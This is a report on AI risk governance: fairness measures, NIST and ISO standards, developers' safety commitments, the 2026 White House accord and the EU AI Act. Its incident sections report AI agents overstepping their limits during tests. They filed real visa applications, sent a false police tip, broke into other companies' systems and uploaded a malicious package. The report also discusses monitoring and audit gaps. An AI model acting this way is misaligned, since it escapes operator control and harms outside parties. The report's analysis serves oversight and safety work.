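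Schwartz and colleagues accept that nobody can reduce the risk of bias to zero. An organisation would not always want to, since an online shop's recommendations, for example, work by favouring what a customer already likes. The aim is to manage harmful bias, but US law only partly helps to define what counts as harmful. Courts recognise disparate treatment, where someone is treated worse than similar people because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. But regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring discrimination across lending, housing and employment.

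### Four measures of one tool

Suppose 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B apply for jobs, and a CV tool selects some of them for interview. In Group A 500 are qualified, and in Group B 200 are. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. An employer could calculate four things for each group:

- **Selection rate:** the share of all applicants whom the tool selects.
- **True positive rate:** the share of qualified applicants whom it selects.
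- **Predictive value:** the share of selected applicants who are in fact qualified.
- **False positive rate:** the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects.

With invented results, the figures might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| True positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Predictive value | 300 of 400 (75%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
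| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A qualified applicant has the same chance of an interview in either group, and recommendations are equally reliable for both. But an unqualified applicant in Group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one in Group B. In hiring, that mistake mostly wastes an hour of the employer's time. With a score like COMPAS, which flags defendants as likely to re-offend, a person could lose their freedom. At the same error rates, the tool would wrongly flag one in five people in Group A who would not have re-offended, compared with one in twenty in Group B.

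The tool also fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is two-fifths of Group A's. Failing the rule does not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer can still try to show that its selection method is related to the job.

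The four-fifths rule may soon stop being official guidance. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring. These guidelines probably include the rule.

### Why the measures conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 that improving the tool generally cannot equalise the last three rows of the table when the groups' base rates differ. The proof uses simple algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate, PPV its predictive value, FPR its false positive rate and N the number of applicants.

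1. The tool selects TPR × p × N qualified applicants.
2. For each of them, it also selects (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified applicants. At a predictive value of 75%, that is one unqualified person for every three qualified ones.
3. The group contains (1 − p) × N unqualified applicants in total. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by this total gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

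- Group A: (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.25 ÷ 0.75) × 0.6 = 0.20.
- Group B: (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.25 ÷ 0.75) × 0.6 = 0.05.

If the true positive rate and the predictive value are the same in both groups, only p ÷ (1 − p) differs, and it is four times as large for Group A. The false positive rates can then match only if the tool never selects an unqualified applicant.

The employer can still equalise the false positive rates if it gives up something else. If it brings Group A's rate down to 5% and keeps the predictive value at 75%, the formula gives Group A a true positive rate of 15%, so the tool would reject 425 of the group's 500 qualified applicants instead of 200. Passing the four-fifths rule would also limit the tool's predictive value for Group B. If the tool still selects 400 people from Group A, it must select at least 320 from Group B, where only 200 are qualified. Even if it selected all 200, its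 predictive value for Group B could not exceed 62.5%.

All this assumes the base rates are correct, but somebody had to decide who was "qualified". If the employer used old performance reviews, and the managers who wrote them underrated Group B, the true number of qualified people in Group B is higher than 200. Every figure in that column would then be unreliable except the selection rate, which can be calculated without judging who is qualified. That is an advantage of the four-fifths rule. Its weakness is that an employer could pass by choosing people from Group B at random.

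### What the standards advise

NIST's Playbook entry for Measure 2.11, the subcategory on fairness and bias, suggests identifying the kinds of harm a system could do and the groups it might harm. It then suggests measuring the harm with general fairness measures where appropriate and with others suited to the setting. The general measures include demographic parity (equal selection rates) and equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates). The worked example shows that a tool can fail both and still have equal predictive values. NIST does not rank these measures, and ISO and IEC describe several such measures in a 2021 technical report on bias but make none of them compulsory.

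When fairness measures conflict, organisations have only NIST's general advice on trade-offs, which is to choose openly and be able to justify the choice. This advice is reasonable but limited. The right measure depends on which mistake hurts people. An employer should worry most about rejecting qualified applicants, and a court about jailing people who would not have re-offended, so NIST could not have settled both cases with one rule.

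An employer can calculate all four measures and publish only the one that makes its tool look best. To avoid suspicion of this, it could name its main measure before seeing any results and report the others afterwards. Neither NIST nor ISO requires it to publish any of the four.

### What removing "diversity, equity and inclusion" would change

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. The heading of Govern 3, which Barrett and colleagues reproduce in their profile, is the most likely to change because it asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) also warns that AI can worsen "inequitable" outcomes and describes responsible AI as "equitable". Those words are less certain to change, but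 NIST might replace them too if it reads the instruction broadly.

None of this would change how anyone tests error rates. Measure 2.11 refers to fairness and bias but contains none of the three words, so NIST could follow the instruction without changing it. An employer that tested the CV tool would find false positive rates of 20% and 5% under either text. Fairness testing would lose support only if NIST also weakened Measure 2.11 or deleted the comparisons between groups that the Playbook suggests.

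The change in wording could still reduce testing indirectly. Under Govern 3, the people who take part in decisions should vary in discipline and experience as well as demographics. If NIST deleted only the demographic part, the hospital that wanted to buy a patient-ranking tool would still have grounds to consult the nurse who runs its extra-care programme. If NIST deleted the whole category, the hospital would have one less reason to do so. Some companies might also take the deletion as a signal to stop collecting data on race and sex, which they need to calculate these rates. NIST has not published the revised text, so the extent of the changes is not yet known.

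### Finding hazards and testing for them

Safety engineers start by listing hazards (sources of potential harm) and then trace how each could lead to an accident. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the nuclear industry combines two techniques for this: fault trees, which work back from an accident to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forward from a fault to its possible results. A fault tree for "car hits pedestrian" at Uber's test unit would probably have had branches for the car failing to predict a pedestrian's path, the car braking too late and the operator not watching.

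NIST does not require either technique, and comparable methods for the most capable AI models are new. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

The standards call for testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and neither is enough alone. Before release, developers often use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but this can miss a great deal. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models that seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, were already selling.

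Some harms also build up too slowly for a short test to reveal. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Across many separate chats, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times and gave harmful advice. A tester who examined one exchange at a time could easily have missed the pattern.

### Safeguards and shutdown

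Older safety standards rank safeguards by how reliable they are. ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and last the information given to users. Design comes first because a guard can fail and people may not read the instructions. If a CV-screening tool penalised career breaks, the best remedy would be to remove that penalty from the model. Having recruiters reread rejected CVs would be a guard, and a warning in the manual would be the weakest option.

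NIST does not rank the responses that Manage 1.3 allows. A vendor could therefore leave a known fault in place and respond by publishing limits on the tool's use, which NIST also wants organisations to document. But safe design is harder with AI than with machinery. Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, but Ziosi and colleagues report that this seems to remove complex scientific knowledge more effectively than simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

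Under Manage 2.4, someone must have the means and the responsibility to override or switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST does not specify how quickly that person must act, or what should happen if they are distracted, as Uber's operator was by a phone.

Advice on AI agents has become more concrete. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends giving an agent access only to what its task requires and, where possible, letting it reach only approved network addresses. It also recommends building ways to stop the agent rapidly and designing security on the assumption that agents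 will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. An outside tester could check most of these controls, but few of the subcategories in the AI RMF.

### How safe is safe enough?

Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If one type of aircraft flew ten million hours a year, a failure at exactly that limit would occur about once a century. The regulator chose the limit, so a manufacturer cannot relax it to suit a new plane.

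Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear industry considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers usually apply a principle known as ALARP, which requires an operator to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, like the NIST framework, does not set the level itself. It is still stricter than the NIST framework because manufacturers must consider safeguards in order of reliability, as in Guide 51, and judge whether all the remaining risks together are acceptable. Separate product standards set some numerical limits, such as how much electric current may leak from a device into a patient. For many devices, a regulator or an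 approved outside body also examines the evidence before sale.

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a threshold might concern how much a model can help someone make a weapon. Ziosi and colleagues object that such a threshold shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is, which also depends on who wants a weapon and what else stops them. Developers also tend to judge each risk separately and leave open whether the total risk is acceptable.

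Some developers instead measure marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model. This comparison can hide a steady rise in risk. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was.

Nobody has written a one-in-a-billion rule like aviation's for chatbots, for good reasons. Engineers have decades of records on how aircraft parts fail, and a plane has one main purpose. A general-purpose model has thousands of purposes, its makers change it often, and some of the worst accidents people fear have never happened. Harms such as discrimination are also hard to express as a probability.

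One alternative is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It requires a developer to explain its reasoning, but it cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create a false sense of safety. These difficulties are much smaller for a sepsis alarm or a CV tool. Each has one purpose and produces countable results, so a standards body could set a limit if its members agreed on one.

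### Who answers for an AI system?

To prevent another Robodebt, an organisation needs someone whose job is to act on warnings. Under Govern 2.1, an organisation should document roles and responsibilities and make them clear to people "throughout the organization", but Govern 2.1 does not require it to tell anyone outside.

Responsibility is less clear when several companies are involved, as when an employer uses a CV tool that one firm built on another firm's model. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies have no standard way to list such dependencies or divide the responsibility for them. Barrett and colleagues propose that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability, or substantially more than the others. The tool's developer would then test for faults that could affect every customer, and the employer would check results among its own applicants.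 The principle is sensible, though two companies could still disagree about which of them knew more.

The standards also ask for documents and procedures that could help outsiders hold an organisation to account. How much outsiders can actually check varies a good deal:

| Tool | What the standards ask for | What an outsider can usually check |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Documented roles and responsibilities | Very little, unless the organisation publishes names |
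| Records | Test results, decisions and logs | A certification auditor can see samples, but the public cannot |
| Model documentation | Purpose, test results and known limits | Whether it exists, and some of its claims if outsiders can use the model |
| Impact assessment | Required by ISO/IEC 42001, suggested by NIST | An auditor can read it, but the organisation need not publish it |
| Appeal | A way to report problems and challenge results | Whether the organisation replies, but not how often appeals succeed |
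| Incident reporting | A plan for communicating incidents | Only the incidents that someone discloses or discovers |

Model documentation is the easiest of these for the public to use. In 2019, researchers proposed the "model card", a short document that gives a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Some developers now publish longer "system cards" for whole products. Barrett and colleagues recommend publishing much of this information but withholding details that would help attackers, such as security weaknesses. Adoption is uneven, and readers cannot check most of the reported numbers themselves.

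Independent testers could check those numbers if they had enough access. Often they can only send a model questions and read its answers, and studies that Ziosi and colleagues cite suggest that such tests miss risks. Deeper access might expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Independence is also a problem. In many early audits that companies called external, the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

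The standards contain little detail on appeals, which matter most to people whom a system has harmed. NIST recommends a way to appeal in Measure 3.3, but it does not set a deadline or require that the person who hears the appeal be able to reverse the decision. Any legal right a rejected applicant has to an explanation comes from a law, not from either standard.

### Incident reporting

An organisation that reports its failures gives others a chance to avoid them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During a test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department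 processed none of them.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. They define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Near-misses can reveal a weak safeguard before anyone suffers. The agencies recommend telling the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They have not yet agreed on a common severity scale, so each organisation sets its own.

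Reports can also come too late. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and the police heard about it in early October, Hoefer writes. He adds that companies have a reason to stay silent, because a candid report explains what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which a lawyer suing the company would want. A company that wrote vaguer reports would be safer in court, but other developers would learn less from them.

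More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed such problems at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST's slides from the workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formally notifying a government body from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and officials. In its November report on the workshop, NIST says it plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources to help model developers prepare. It also wants to improve how organisations collect evidence and share information, and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

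The Future Society (2026), a non-profit organisation, reported similar gaps after its 2025 meeting, the Athens Roundtable. Its report lists inconsistent definitions of an incident, late detection, poor documentation of systems in use, and response plans that exist only on paper. Two gatherings with different hosts produced similar lists, which suggests that the gaps are real, though neither list shows how often the gaps lead to harm.

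These plans are poorly suited to ordinary discrimination. A CV tool that wrongly rejects women is doing what its operator told it to do, so this is not a control incident. NIST intends to write recommendations on AI misuse and malfunction, but its *AI Incident Management*, another set of workshop slides, describes their focus as harm "particularly to national security and public safety". Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, cover a wider range of harms. Nobody has to report to either, so a biased CV tool will normally appear there only if an applicant, journalist or researcher has found the bias and made it public.

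## What have the developers of the most capable models promised?

NIST and ISO wrote their documents for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have also made public promises about their own work. Governments requested most of these promises in four rounds between 2023 and 2026 and set no penalty for breaking them.

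### The White House commitments, July 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The White House called in the heads of several leading companies that month, and on 21 July it announced a set of voluntary commitments.

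Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises:

1. Test models before release, with both staff and outsiders trying to make them misbehave.
2. Share information about risks with governments and with each other.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
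4. Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop ways, such as watermarks, to show people when AI made a picture or recording.
6. Publish what each model can do, where it fails and what it is suitable for.
7. Research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any model already on the market, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could therefore keep selling its existing models without testing them again. The signatories intended to keep the promises until regulations on much the same issues came into force, which has not happened at the federal level. The White House did not appoint anyone to check whether the signatories kept their promises.

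### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The 2023 promise to test models still allowed a company to release a model whatever the tests found. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, addressed this gap. Each signatory agreed to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable and to publish its policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep the model's risks below the company's own limits.

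This promise goes further than any other in the four rounds, and it had the widest range of signatories. The first sixteen included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as most of the large American developers. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia.

No outside body checks whether the companies set strict enough limits or keep to them. The signatories agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none do. Several companies had not published a policy by the Paris deadline.

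### How a frontier safety framework works

The policies that companies promised in Seoul are called frontier safety frameworks. A company lists the severe harms it fears and chooses a capability threshold for each one. It tests its models against these thresholds during development. When a model reaches a threshold, or the company can no longer show that it hasn't, the company adds safeguards.

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon.

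Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another could also use the model without its usual safeguards. According to the model's system card, the first group's plans scored 25% on average and the second group's 63%, each with a margin of about 13 percentage points. Someone with a better plan would still have much to do to acquire a weapon. But Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and under its policy this was enough to trigger the safeguards, even though it had not concluded that the model had done so.

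Some of those safeguards limited what users could do. Anthropic added programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones, and it offered rewards to people who found ways around them. Other safeguards protected the weights, since a thief could run a stolen copy without those programs. For example, Anthropic required a second person to approve certain kinds of access and limited how fast data could leave its network.

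Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors, and nobody outside the company has a veto. Shortly before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated attackers inside the company. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready. It now promises to delay only when, broadly, it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It also publishes regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

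Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. That may well be true, but it was equally true in 2023. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the company's limits. OpenAI's April 2025 policy similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

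Even so, these policies have an advantage over the NIST framework because they are public. An employer that follows NIST can record its risk tolerance in a file that applicants never see. Anthropic published its threshold and its promise to stop, so outsiders noticed when it withdrew the promise and could ask why.

### The Hiroshima reports, 2025

The G7 governments began their own work on advanced AI at a summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, prompted by the same rapid spread of chatbots and image generators. The code of conduct they issued that October lists eleven actions, including testing models and labelling AI-made content. At first nobody had a systematic way to check whether developers were following it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a common questionnaire on topics including how a developer identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents.

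Companies take part by answering the questions, without signing anything, and the OECD publishes their answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese telecommunications companies.

The OECD does not audit the answers. Readers can compare developers' descriptions of their testing more easily than when each developer chose its own headings, but they cannot tell from these descriptions whether the testing was any good. Because the questionnaire covers a company's general practices, a report can be accurate and complete without showing how a particular model performed.

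### The agent incidents of summer 2026

An AI agent is a system that acts on its own to complete a task, for example by running programs or using websites. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its Claude models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers download code to use in their own products. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in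 these four cases. British government testers reported a separate one.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN. *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

The case with the greatest political effect was a break-in involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nolan reported that by early August OpenAI had published details of how the agents coordinated during the break-in. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* credits the incident with starting the latest push for safety measures. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have since filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that the company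 broke California's computer fraud law and cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defense.

On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, emails the newspaper had seen showed executives asking for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks.

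Earlier commitments offered only partial protection against this kind of failure. They mostly covered what customers or thieves might do with a model, and they treated testing as a safeguard. In this case, the tests themselves exposed outsiders to harm before any customer had misused anything. Hugging Face had not consented to the tests, much as pedestrians in Tempe had not consented to Uber's road tests.

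### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a meeting on 29 September. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. The document has two pages, one of them for signatures. Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social media site.

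webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as it wants, during training and after release. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
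2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This organisation independently assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

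The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the wording about hacking to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

If the newspaper's account is right, the second and fourth layers could have helped at OpenAI, where executives overruled staff who had raised concerns. An internal team with a direct line to independent directors would have had somewhere else to take the warning, unlike the lawyers who questioned Robodebt. Much would still have depended on whether the directors understood the warning and were willing to delay a product.

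A weakness of the second and third layers is that auditors check whether controls work *as intended*, and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer chooses to review one in every 1,000 of its agents' test sessions, at random, for signs that an agent has entered an outside system. If agents do this in twenty sessions in a year, the chance that the reviewers see even one of them is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. An auditor could still confirm that the control works as intended, because the developer reviews the share it promised to. Auditors of ISO/IEC 42001 have the same problem when a company sets its own limits.

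The accord adds an outside assessment for every signatory and a named group of directors who must hear the results. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it has no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. It does not cancel those commitments, which five of the six companies made at the summit and Nvidia made later.

The accord also has no means of enforcement, as Duball points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that about ten people would join a committee to watch over the arrangement and that he would name someone to oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

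### Who did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies missing. Both made the 2023 and 2024 commitments, develop their own models, and rent out the computing power that other companies' models run on.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
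| Nvidia | Yes, in the second group | Yes, after the summit | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |

Because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, they have not promised the public that they will have all four layers, and the deadlines that followed do not apply to them. A company can still have these controls without signing. Microsoft, for instance, may already have an internal safety team and outside evaluators.

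The White House accord also covers only American companies, while the Seoul list included developers from Europe, Asia and the Gulf. A foreign developer that has made none of the four promises can still release a model for anyone to download. This limits what the accord could achieve, even if every signatory complied fully.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. The administration has since set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 3 December it met the six signatories and agreed on deadlines with them, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

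| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that those controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have its committee of independent directors meet and review compliance |

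The dates make the promises much easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name and a copy of its roadmap. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes reporters at the news site Semafor, who thought the meeting "adds heft" to the accord but still described it as nonbinding.

The last item is weaker than the others because a company that fails to hold the board meeting can reply that it aimed to. Stan also notes that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A signatory could hire a firm on 31 December and still have no audit report a year later without missing a deadline.

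The order of the deadlines is also slightly odd. The companies had four weeks to choose an auditor, but they have another month to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. An auditor hired early could point out gaps in a draft. But if the auditor helps write the standards, it will later be partly checking its own work.

### The dispute over auditors

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses technology companies' security and AI management. She points out that the accord leaves open who is qualified to do the audits, what makes an auditor independent and how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality.

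She gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and writes a favourable report. Customers may take the report as approval of the whole system, even though the evaluator never looked at the main risks. After the events of the summer, a developer could ask for an audit of its chatbot's answers about chemical weapons and leave out the computers on which it tests agents, and nothing in the accord would prevent this.

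Desai also worries that a developer may dispute an evaluator's finding of a serious security weakness or try to narrow the audit's scope. An evaluator that wants the contract again next year has a reason to soften its report, and the independent directors would then read the softened version. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the developer before they start, work from defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to outside checks on their quality. She also wants them to report what they examined and what they excluded.

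*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary linked to Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a similar case for rules. It argues that a credible audit market would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms sell assessments and would probably gain from the rules their representatives propose. Strict qualifications would keep out cheaper competitors, and detailed criteria would make audits longer and more expensive. Desai discloses that Schellman provides the kind of service she is writing about. The firms' interest is a good reason to be careful about the remedies, especially any that would limit the work to firms like theirs. It does not weaken the complaint, since anyone can read the accord's short text and confirm that it contains no such rules.

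Technical evaluators could also do this work. Desai accepts that they understand how models behave and how people attack them, whereas assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls and records. A developer that hires only one kind of expert could miss problems the other would find. An accountant might miss a flaw in the isolation of a test computer, and a security researcher might not notice that the safety team reports to the executive whose product it is supposed to check.

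At one of their regular meetings, the signatories could adopt existing rules for auditors, such as ISO/IEC 42006's ban on advising audit clients. They might find it harder to agree on how much access to give auditors, because of the risk of leaks.

The accord also does not require companies to publish even a summary of the reports, which go to the directors. Yet the text expresses the hope that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A company could publish the auditor's name, the scope, the main conclusions and the number of serious problems it has not yet fixed, while keeping the details of security flaws secret. Without at least that much, people outside the company have to trust its word that the audit went well, roughly as they did before the accord.

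### The case for the accord as a start

Zuckerberg described the accord as a start and told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei also called it a start, adding that the technology has "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were still under discussion. In the accord, the companies commit to the four layers whether or not a law requires them, and accept that it "may make sense to codify" them later.

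This argument has some merit. Six competitors agreed on a common structure about two months after Anthropic's first disclosure, faster than Congress could have passed a law. An outside audit is also more than most of them had promised before, and within ten weeks they had agreed to dates. Companies that have already built these teams would find a later law less disruptive, and legislators could see which parts had worked. OpenAI made a similar argument before the summer's incidents. Its June 2026 paper, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, counts the existing White House commitments among the building blocks of a national system for managing frontier risks.

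Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He objects that the accord does not change the companies' incentives. Each company still gains by releasing a better model before its rivals, while outsiders such as Hugging Face suffer part of the harm when something goes wrong.

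The people at the 29 September meeting also had different ideas about what the accord should lead to. Amodei has argued for slowing the development of the most capable models. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished. Trump still opposes federal legislation, so for now any next step depends on the companies.

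## How do voluntary standards differ from binding regulation?

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable new models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they have signed a voluntary commitment. The Act also covers everyday business software such as CV-scoring tools, and its rules for these are the easiest to compare with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

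### Tiers set by legislators

An employer that follows NIST decides for itself how risky its CV tool is. Under the Act, EU legislators have already decided, by sorting AI systems into tiers, mainly according to their use:

- Banned uses include software that infers job applicants' emotions from their faces or voices.
- High-risk uses are legal but carry strict duties. Annex III of the Act lists many of them, including uses in hiring, credit, education and policing. AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk.
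- Chatbots and image generators carry duties of openness. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, for example.
- Everything else, such as spam filters and film recommenders, carries almost no duties.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes this arrangement as an attempt to prevent serious harm under uncertainty without burdening low-risk systems.

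ISO 31000 starts from a company's own objectives, whereas the Act's tiers reflect possible harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The Act therefore lists hiring as high-risk even if wrongly rejecting applicants does not harm the employer.

Whether hiring software is classified as high-risk depends on what it does. In examples published by the European Commission, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even when recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are the main input to their decision. Software that only sorts CVs into a searchable database or schedules interviews is not subject to the high-risk duties. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns employers that adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification. This seems right, because a recruiter who reads only the top-scoring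 fifth of CVs cannot pick anyone from the rest.

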